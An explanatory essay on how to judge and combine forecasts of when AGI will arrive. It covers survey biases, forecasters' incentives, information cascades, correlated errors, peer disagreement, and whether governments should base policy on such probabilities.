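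Researchers' dates also vary with where they studied as undergraduates, which has little to do with technical knowledge. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Both groups publish at the same few conferences and in the same journal, and can read the same papers. Some of the gap may come from differences in what they work on, but the technology itself seems unlikely to explain all of it.

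Critics argue that organisers selected superforecasters for skill at predicting near-term political events, which may not help with a new technology decades from now. They also say that superforecasters' 2022 predictions about computing power were badly wrong and came before ChatGPT. The ChatGPT objection applies only to old forecasts, since LEAP's superforecasters have seen everything the public has.

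Sarma and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether knowledge of AI or forecasting skill matters more, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one against the other. That is slightly too strong, because the XPT offered a little evidence. AI experts did better than superforecasters on four AI questions but were level with them overall. This evidence doesn't support a precise weighting, especially for forecasts that reach to 2050.

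Full-time forecasters have given the question the thought that Grace found missing in her respondents. Some also publish predictions about the next year or two and grade them, which gives them more of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential. This should make them better at predicting the next steps in AI progress, but it helps less with AGI, as the more careful among them admit. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance of artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. The middle 80% of his forecast therefore covers 168 years.

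### Who becomes an expert

Expert opinion partly reflects who chose to become an expert. Suppose that 300 students hold random views about when AGI will arrive. A hundred expect it in 2035, a hundred in 2060 and a hundred in 2100. A career in AI seems more exciting to those who expect AGI sooner, so 60 of the first group join the field, 20 of the second and 10 of the third. The median student expects AGI in 2060, but two thirds of the new experts expect it in 2035, so selection alone makes the experts' median 25 years earlier.

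Real groups show this pattern. In Armstrong's corrected data, researchers working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. In a February 2026 survey of leaders and thinkers in AI safety, the middle half of the 59 who agreed to share their answers put their median date for AGI between about 2032 and 2037. In ESPAI 2023, the middle half of median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The surveys used different definitions and were more than two years apart, but who took part probably explains much of the gap. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career making it safe, and people who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and go to different meetings.

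The companies that build AI attract believers too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect something like the scenario in *AI 2027*, though staff there disagree a lot.

In 2015, AI Impacts guessed that selection of this kind makes a group's median about two decades too early. Survey medians were then typically thirty or forty years away, so the guess doesn't justify simply adding twenty years to a forecast made today. Twenty extra years would lengthen a forty-year wait by half but more than quadruple a six-year one. If selection instead shortens people's estimates by a constant proportion, the six-year wait should become about nine years. Nobody knows whether the bias works like this, but a proportional correction seems more plausible than a fixed one when expected waits have shrunk so much.

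Specialists may also expect AGI sooner because the evidence convinced them, and they then changed careers because of it. In that case, the group would include the people who understood the question best, and correcting for their optimism would discard what they had learned. Surveying opinions at a single point in time can't separate this from the students' case, because both produce a group that expects AGI soon.

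It would help to ask people for their forecasts before they enter the field and then follow them for years, but none of the surveys described here does so. ESPAI's respondents are less affected by this problem than AI safety researchers or forecasters, since a person can join machine learning for the salary or the mathematics without any view on AGI. They still aren't a neutral sample, because people who think machine learning will never achieve much are unlikely to publish at its conferences.

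### Who answers the survey

A second filter operates when researchers decide whether to reply. In 2023, 85% of those whom the survey reached did not. Suppose that respondents gave HLMI an average 35% chance within 20 years, as those in ESPAI's fixed-years group did, and that everyone who stayed silent would have averaged 25%. The average for all the researchers would then be:

0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 25% = 26.5%

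That is much closer to the view of the people who didn't respond. A survey with a low response rate could be heavily biased, though the low rate alone doesn't show that it is.

Grace and colleagues argue that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get around 10%, and a survey of life scientists got 15.7%. The team kept the invitation vague and paid respondents. They also looked for signs of response bias, both in who took the survey and in who answered some individual questions, and found none that would change the results much.

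These precautions are better than those behind most forecasts that people quote. They make a large bias less likely, but no check can directly compare respondents' opinions with those of people who didn't respond. Response rates have also fallen, from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and about 10% in the December 2024 round, which produced the most recent ESPAI dates.

The direction of the remaining bias is unclear. People who find AGI exciting may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would make ESPAI's dates too early. But the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect rapid progress, and that would make its dates too late.

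### Who gains from an early date

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, bluntly questioned the motives behind short timelines. She argued that they attract money, since a project to build AI, or to make it safe, seems more valuable if AI is coming soon. She described an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, which meant outsiders couldn't check the claim. The organisation's justification was that publishing its reasons would help others build AGI sooner. In the debate about the essay, critics of the AI field added that fear of rivals also attracts money, because if somebody else is about to build AGI, "we" must have the resources to build it first.

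One reply was that "scam" is the wrong word, because people can honestly report a conclusion that wishful thinking has distorted, and calling them liars makes it harder to discuss the distortion. Another was that many of those who expected AGI soon were professors or worked at non-profits, and so had less to gain than company heads. But non-profits also have to persuade donors that their cause is urgent, which weakens this reply. Taylor's twenty-year example runs until about 2039, but AI has so far improved faster than most forecasters expected, so her argument would have misled anyone who took it as a reason to expect slow progress.

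The same accusation applies with more force to the heads of AI companies, who need investors, customers and staff. Critics say it is their job to overhype, and that nobody would rely on a cryptocurrency executive to predict the future of cryptocurrency. But a company head who predicts AGI soon also invites regulation, as Sarma and colleagues note. Many of the companies' employees also expect very fast progress, which makes it less likely that the leaders are simply lying. It doesn't rule out bias, because the employees chose to work there and often own shares.

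Companies' investments are better evidence than their leaders' statements. Sarma and colleagues describe investment as a bet by informed people who stand to lose if they are wrong. The evidence is still imperfect, because investors can all become too optimistic at the same time. Investment also doesn't indicate a date for AGI, because a data centre can pay for itself without AGI.

Forecasters outside the companies have motives too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that *AI 2027* was partly an attempt to "wake up the world", and a vivid early date does that better than a late one. But he has also revised his forecast in the direction that works against this aim. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 he moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, which made it easy for critics to mock the title of his best-known work.

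A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. The odds formula shows by how much. Suppose that an unbiased expert has a 60% chance of announcing a short timeline if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it is far off. The announcement triples the odds, so a reader who began at 25% should move to 50%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the expert is really fundraising and would announce a short timeline whatever the truth. The chances of hearing one become:

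if AGI is near: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

if AGI is far off: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The odds now rise by only a third, so the reader's estimate should move from 25% to about 31%. Suspicion of the forecast removes most of its value as evidence, but it is never a reason to think AGI is further away than before.

If this same expert announces a *long* timeline, the reader can give it full weight, because someone trying to raise money would never have said it. In this example, it halves the odds and lowers the reader's estimate from 25% to about 14%, as it would coming from an unbiased expert. When the head of an AI company says that AGI is further off than people think, the statement deserves more attention than his usual optimism.

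Academics may have the opposite motive, to predict late dates. People still quote Herbert Simon's failed predictions more than sixty years later, while hardly anyone remembers the scientists in Michie's poll who expected a long wait. Predicting 2080 instead of 2030 also spares a professor from having to explain a mistake to colleagues, because the professor will have retired by then. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, about 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. That question was about risk, not dates, but it suggests that researchers can lose some of their colleagues' respect by making dramatic claims about AI.

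ESPAI reduces this pressure by keeping answers anonymous. AI Impacts estimated that experts' public predictions are somewhat earlier than their survey answers. Fear of embarrassment should make public dates later, so up to 2015 the rewards for announcing an early date seem to have outweighed that fear overall, though perhaps not for university researchers. A professor who risks their reputation by publicly naming an early date therefore provides stronger evidence than a company head who names the same one.

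## How far should agreement among forecasters change one's own estimate?

If one professor publicly names an early date for AGI, that is some evidence that AGI is near. Ten professors who name the same date provide more evidence only if they didn't all get it from the same source. Many people who follow AI closely may have gotten their date from the same source.

### Whose timelines are they?

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke wrote that effective altruists often asked each other for their timelines, but that he seldom heard anyone explain where their number came from. He suspected that only a small fraction had worked out a forecast for themselves. If he was right, they were treating each other's dates as independent evidence when perhaps ten people had produced them all. He feared that the community would come to think the question was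 more or less settled, and that groups of friends would converge on similar dates for no good reason.

In October 2022, Clarke's survey asked 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were the respondents' own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, whose brain-based model had a median date of around 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, were the next most common. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster because they thought some people's views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Three of the five most popular forecasters may therefore provide well under three independent opinions.

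Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the 91 respondents may not represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who discusses AI timelines. The survey also recorded only names, not how much weight respondents gave them. The many respondents who named themselves may have exaggerated their independence, since having one's own view carries some prestige in these circles. One respondent later wrote that they had probably been too eager to claim an independent view, and that much of what they had thought was their own came from spending time with people who had absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

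As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people say whom they defer to, and how. A listener learns much more from "I defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most" than from "median 2040". A commenter on Clarke's post added that people can defer without noticing. Someone who hears technical reasons for an early date may believe they are judging the reasons, but they have heard only those the speaker chose to pass on.

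### How a wrong answer spreads

People can reach near-unanimous agreement by copying one another, even when everyone behaves sensibly. Economists call this an information cascade, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a well-known model of it in 1992.

Suppose people take turns announcing whether they think AGI will arrive by 2040. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three, and each hears all the earlier announcements. The first two people say yes. The third person's evidence points to no, but she infers that the first two had evidence for yes, so she says yes as well. The fourth person realises that she would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was and also says yes. Everyone after him does the same, so even if a hundred people agree, their agreement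 reflects only the first two people's evidence.

If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is:

(1/3)² / [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 1/5

If all hundred had instead written down what their own evidence showed before hearing anyone else's view, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

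A probability reveals more than a yes or no, so cascades should be less complete among forecasters who state probabilities. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 45% after hearing her colleagues still reveals something about her own evidence, but only to people who know she started at 30%.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Forecasters can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they may have read the same papers or misunderstood a survey question in the same way. Statisticians measure this with the average correlation between forecasters' errors, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

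Averaging *n* independent forecasts, each with an error variance of σ², reduces the variance to σ²/n. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The effective number of independent opinions is the number of independent forecasters who would have given an average just as accurate:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

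| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,580 (as in ESPAI 2024) | 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, however many people a survey includes. ESPAI's large samples therefore make it a good measure of what AI researchers think, but they do much less to make the researchers' average forecast accurate.

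Nobody can yet measure how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI dates are, because the errors aren't known. The correlation is unlikely to be close to zero, since several groups of forecasters underestimated progress on the same benchmarks. Errors can be correlated even when forecasts differ widely. If a question's wording makes everyone's answer ten years too early, forecasts of 2035 and 2090 both include that error.

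Adding a different kind of forecaster helps more than adding more of the same kind. If a panel has 50 AI researchers and 50 superforecasters, and errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, the 100 people are worth about 4.8 independent opinions. A panel of 100 people from one group would be worth about 3.3. This is a good reason to consult ESPAI, LEAP and Metaculus together, although each group can read the others' results, which may make their errors more correlated.

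### When equals disagree

Even if a reader knew how many independent opinions a panel was worth, they would still have to decide how much weight to give their own opinion relative to the panel's. Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which one person disagrees with one "epistemic peer", someone they consider just as likely to be right.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each diner owes $43, the other that it is $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine tonight. Christensen thinks each should give the two answers roughly equal credence. He extends this to two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data and give rain a 55% and a 45% chance. He thinks each should move towards the other's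 estimate, even though forecasting the weather takes judgement as well as arithmetic.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues for giving a peer's view equal weight. In his example, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn who won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, after enough disagreements she could be almost certain that she was the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, because her only evidence would be that her friend kept disagreeing with her. He accepts the consequence that the independent views of 99 peers should swamp one's own.

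Both arguments depend on a principle called Independence, which *From Independence to Conciliationism* sets out and then disputes. When people judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with them, the principle requires them to set aside the reasoning behind their own answer. Otherwise anyone could dismiss every critic for reaching the wrong conclusion.

Equal weighting is often hard to apply in practice. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and most other questions that bear on it. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she doesn't regard her as a peer on abortion, and equal weighting doesn't apply. The same can happen with AI timelines. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 probably also disagree about what benchmarks measure and whether larger models will learn to handle messy work, so each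 can conclude that the other's judgement is poor.

This doesn't excuse most people who argue about AI from deferring to others, because they can compare records on forecasts that have come due without first agreeing about AGI. Elga himself thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls views like these "Conciliatory", and views that let people keep most of their confidence "Steadfast". Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores what the original evidence supports, which he thinks should count along with the fact of disagreement. If one of two peers has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, they aren't in the same position, even if neither can tell. Kelly's view seems right when a reader has found a definite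 mistake in a forecaster's model, such as a miscopied growth rate, but it is much less useful to a reader who only has a feeling that the panel is wrong.

Another problem with equal weighting is that not everyone believes in it, so by its own standard, anyone who does should become less confident that it is correct (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*). Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that this had made him less confident, but joked that he was probably still a bit more confident than his own theory allowed.

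### Modesty and its critics

In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis (2017) recommended equal weighting as a general rule, arguing that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer, and almost none against real experts. In his example, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows only that they are equally good judges should say 60%, which over thousands of trees would be more accurate than always siding with one of them. Adam should also say 60%, since he has no more reason than the outsider to think his own estimate is the better one. If he then adjusts the answer towards his own reasons, he counts them twice, because they already produced his 80%.

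Lewis recommends finding the people most likely to be experts, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. Experts clearly disagree about when AGI will arrive, so this advice applies to confident sceptics as much as to confident enthusiasts, and it does not support dismissing early dates.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, defends relying on one's own judgement more often. He argues that institutions can get stuck in bad habits that nobody inside them has an incentive to fix, and that an outsider who understands the incentives can sometimes see where the experts are wrong. Lewis, in the discussion below his essay, reduced this position to two claims, that a careful outsider would do better than the experts on a fair number of subjects, and that outsiders can reliably tell which subjects these are.

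Lewis doubted the second claim because he thought the book's main examples were weak. One concerned Japan's central bank, where Yudkowsky had taken his argument from a recognised authority, and another was a medical treatment tried on one person. Lewis credited Yudkowsky and his circle with one big success, on AI, and little else, although a defender had argued that their record was very strong. Settling this would take a list of the predictions the group made in advance, including those that failed.

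Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for AI timelines than for most subjects, because AI researchers aren't paid to predict when AGI will arrive and get no feedback on their dates. An outsider can therefore doubt those dates without claiming to understand AI better than the researchers do. But the outsider gets no feedback either. Lewis would ask "How are you better?", and showing only that the experts are bad at predicting AGI's arrival doesn't answer that question.

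If everyone practises modesty by moving their estimate towards other people's, some opinions can be counted too heavily. Suppose Beatrice's own judgement is 40%, but she adopts 60% after averaging it with Adam's 80%, while Adam doesn't change his. Charlie, whose own judgement is also 40%, then asks them both and averages 80%, 60% and 40% to get 60%. The average of the three original judgements is only 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's answer was Adam's.

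A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight in turn, with each person mixing their own estimate with the average so far. The more people deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. But individual guesses were most accurate when everyone's guess was about 78% the average and 22% their own estimate, and in crowds that deferred less than that, any one person did best by copying the average outright. People who want to be right therefore have a reason to copy, even though the group learns less when they do. The simulation was unpublished and depended on particular assumptions, but cascades involve the same conflict between individual and group accuracy.

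Lewis suggests keeping two estimates, one "by my lights" and one with everything considered. Forecasters should usually publish the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and act on the second.

### Choosing between rival experts

Most readers of AI forecasts are not the experts' peers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who can't judge the subject directly can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, what people able to assess expertise think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

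Goldman's five tests favour different forecasters of AI timelines. A layperson can notice whether a forecaster answers objections or avoids them, but a good debater can still be wrong. Credentials favour professors of machine learning, although a professorship certifies skill in research, not forecasting. Suspicion of motives counts most against company heads who predict AGI soon. Past record is the best of the five tests because a novice can check it without understanding the method, just as anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. People who expected fast progress have the better record on AI benchmarks, but no one yet has a record on AGI itself.

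Novices most easily go wrong by counting supporters. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting how many people hold each view is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can add something even when they aren't independent. One reason to agree with him is that choosing whom to follow can take judgement. If someone defers to Cotra after comparing several models of AI progress, their deference is a little evidence that her model is better than the others, but it isn't if they defer to her because their friends do.

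### When there is no field of experts

In 2021, Karnofsky argued that no job or credential makes someone an expert on AI timelines. He compared relying on AI researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions. He himself put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky considered how someone should respond to an argument that seems sound but lacks expert consensus. He and his colleagues had checked whether they were wrong by talking to AI researchers and economists, writing technical reports on the main arguments, and commissioning outside reviews. They found no fatal flaw, and Karnofsky concluded that people should be willing to act on the argument. He wrote that if everyone ignored ideas until a robust consensus backed them, it was hard to see how any true idea could move from the fringe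 to acceptance.

This is a good argument against waiting for a consensus. It gives less support to Karnofsky's particular numbers, because an unsuccessful search for flaws is only as convincing as the search was thorough. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the case for early dates contains a fatal flaw. If reviewers would find such a flaw 60% of the time, a clean review should lower the reader's estimate to:

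(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If they would find it 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 44%. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of self-delusion and insularity, and his colleagues commissioned the reviews, so some readers will prefer the 44% figure, but the argument deserves some weight under either figure.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose that a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and a panel gives it 15%. The reader should first check that both are forecasting the same thing, since two definitions of AGI can produce a gap this large without any disagreement. If they are, the simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

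0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15% = 37.5%

Another method averages the log-odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

reader: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

panel: ln(0.15 / 0.85) ≈ −1.73

The average is about −0.66, which converts back to a probability of about 34%. Either method can also give the panel's estimate more or less weight than the reader's.

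| Weight on the panel | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 51% | 49% |
| One half | 37.5% | 34% |
| Four fifths | 24% | 21% |

Averaging probabilities is right if the reader thinks that one of the two views is correct but doesn't know which. If the panel and the reader are equally likely to be the one that understands AI progress, the probability of AGI by 2035 is the average of their estimates, 37.5%.

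Averaging log-odds suits a case where both have looked at much the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength to some degree. It also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose a breakthrough doubles everyone's odds. Averaging log-odds gives a combined forecast of about 51% either way. Averaging probabilities gives 50.5% if the reader updates each forecast before averaging, and 54.5% if the reader updates the average instead.

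When log-odds are averaged, one overconfident forecaster can dominate the result. If the panel had given 0.01% instead of 15%, averaging log-odds with equal weights would yield about 1%, while averaging probabilities would yield 30%. The 1% figure makes sense only if the panel has evidence strong enough to justify odds of 10,000 to 1, and nobody has such evidence about AGI.

Neither kind of average is right if the reader and the panel have entirely separate evidence. The reader should then combine the evidence itself. Suppose that both started from a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The combined odds are:

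(reader's odds × panel's odds) / starting odds = (1.5 × 0.176) / 0.333 ≈ 0.79

This is a probability of about 44%. The division is necessary because each forecast already includes the starting odds, which would otherwise count twice. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed multiplying the two people's odds without dividing, which works only if both start from an even chance. Here it would give 21%.

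The same formula applies when the panel agrees with the reader. Suppose both say 60%. If the panel's evidence is entirely separate from the reader's, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 / 0.333, or 6.75, and the reader should move from 60% to 87%. If the panel has only read the same articles as the reader and made the same judgement, the reader should stay at 60%. Treating shared evidence as separate therefore changes the answer by 27 percentage points, compared with less than four for choosing the wrong average in the original example.

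The main error is counting the same evidence twice, which can happen gradually. A reader whose estimate is 60% sees a panel's forecast of 15% in a newspaper, averages the two and moves to 37.5%. When a second newspaper reports the same forecast, the reader averages again and moves to 26%. A third report brings the estimate to 21%, close to the panel's own, although the later reports contained no new evidence. It helps to write down the original 60% and list the sources that have already changed it.

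How much weight a reader should give a panel of specialists depends on how often the reader would expect to be right when they disagree, judged without considering the particular dispute. A reader who gives the panel only one fifth of the weight is claiming to be right in four out of five disagreements. Few people could support that claim, even against a panel with a poor record.

The panel's size matters less than it seems to. The 100 forecasters are worth only 3.3 independent opinions. If the reader is as accurate as any one of them but makes unrelated errors, the best weights are 77% for the panel and 23% for the reader, and averaging the probabilities with those weights gives about 26%. If the reader's errors are as closely related to the panelists' as theirs are to each other, the reader is effectively the 101st panelist and deserves a weight of less than 1%. An outsider's opinion is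 therefore most valuable when it rests on evidence the panel hasn't considered, rather than on the same podcasts the panelists listen to.

### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Because so many well-informed people disagree, he wrote, a narrow range of dates requires near-certainty that one's peers are wrong. Many of the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, also have wide ranges.

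Ord suggested that it would be reasonable to blend the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, which had very different medians but overlapped a good deal. Blending them means averaging their probabilities for each year, which keeps both the very early and the very late dates that any of them took seriously. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, and the middle 80% of his forecast ran from three to a hundred years away. A forecast this broad can still be alarming, since he gave about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years.

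One forecaster who replied to Ord deferred much less. They gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They said that taking other experts into account only made their forecast a bit wider and their median somewhat later. They usually published numbers closer to the view they held before deferring, to avoid starting a cascade.

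That forecaster's practice is compatible with Ord's advice because the two serve different purposes. Forecasters who have studied the question help everyone else most by publishing the forecast they would make before deferring to others, even if it is narrow and unusual. A reader who combines several such forecasts will end up with a broad one.

Another reply concerned Ord's milestone, which he had described with several examples, including AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned and AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable. The critic pointed out that these could happen at very different times, and that people might argue for years about whether the first had happened. Ord agreed that the examples were vague but knew of no precise definition that would help him predict how long people have to prepare. When forecasts of such a milestone are combined,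 part of the spread may come from people forecasting different events. A precise question would remove that part but leave any error that all the forecasters share, so the range should be somewhat wider than their disagreement alone suggests.

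## Should governments act on these forecasts?

A government that acts on a forecast spends other people's money or limits what they may do, so it has to be able to tell them why, unlike a private reader who merely accepts a broad forecast. Some critics think forecasts about advanced AI are too weak to justify such action.

### The case against using probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, identifies only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic of such an estimate and argues that all three fail.

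A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a set of comparable drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

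The forecaster can also derive the number from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often much larger ones happen, and data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would ruin global agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it looks like zero on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

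They also argue that a good track record wouldn't justify trusting such numbers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to reliably show which is better. That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck in their scores would cancel out and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, but nobody has anything like that many scored forecasts about AI.

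Their political argument is that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine. An official who restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast owes an explanation to the people who would lose by it, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race owes none. The official can get that explanation only from the forecaster. "Justification is essential to legitimacy of government and the exercise of power," they write. They therefore think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined numbers.

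### From extinction to arrival dates

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, so their argument applies only partly to the date of AGI.

| Claim | Extinction caused by AI | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| There is no reference class | True | True of AGI, but not of many steps towards it |
| There is no tested theory | True | True, even of models based on computing power |
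| The numbers are guesses | True | True of most survey answers, less so of published models |
| Nobody can measure forecasters' skill | True | Partly true, since forecasts of nearer milestones come due |
| It is unclear what counts as the event | Mostly false | True |

The argument about rare events applies least here. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance of happening when the true chance is 5%. She expects 20 to happen but sees about ten, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. A few hundred forecasts are therefore enough to reveal an error of that size. But a good score on near-term milestones doesn't prove that she can predict when AGI will arrive.

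The problem of definitions is worse for AGI than for extinction. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but noted that the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They added that if they believed the same forecast for AGI in a fuller sense, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global priority.

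Preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting people's freedom, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. But even a perfectly reliable date for AGI would not justify a restriction by itself, because it doesn't show whether AGI will be dangerous. A government that wants to restrict AI because AGI is near must also judge what harm AGI might do, and the original argument applies in full to that judgment.

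### Stated and hidden probabilities

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people who take a position on AI policy already have expectations about the future, whether or not they state them as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asked by how much. They also recommended policies compatible with a range of estimates, and she asked what range. A reader of their essay similarly objected that if the risk can't be forecast, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay, but the objection shows that people who reject others' probability estimates still need their own.

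Hickman thinks numbers are also clearer than phrases such as "almost certainly not", which people interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good counterexample in Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which experts found alarmingly high.

The advantage of a number is that others can check it, even when the forecaster has made a mistake. In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Those numbers don't fit together. After the attack, the estimate can be at most:

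0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If it were any higher, the chance of an attack followed by extinction would exceed the sceptic's estimate of the total chance of extinction. Nobody could have caught this inconsistency if the sceptic had only promised to become "much more worried".

Forecasters can also check their predictions against what happened. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success that Hickman picked afterwards, and it concerned a war, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works. Officials will have to decide what to do about AGI before they can check whether the AGI forecasts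 were accurate.

Hickman is right that a policy made without stated probabilities still relies on unstated ones. But stating a probability doesn't make it reliable, so an official should publish the reasons for the number along with the number itself. Officials should also prefer decisions that would still make sense if the number were badly wrong.

### Uncertainty is not a reason to expect a late date

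Officials who conclude that the forecasts are unreliable still can't assume that AGI is far off. If nobody knows when it will arrive, it may arrive soon. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen on the dangers of AI, but he says people made the same mistake about AI timelines for years.

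Toby Ord recommends broad timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, but he fears that many ministers would choose whichever date in the credible range suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears from experts that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but makes no plans because the experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because that probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be left.

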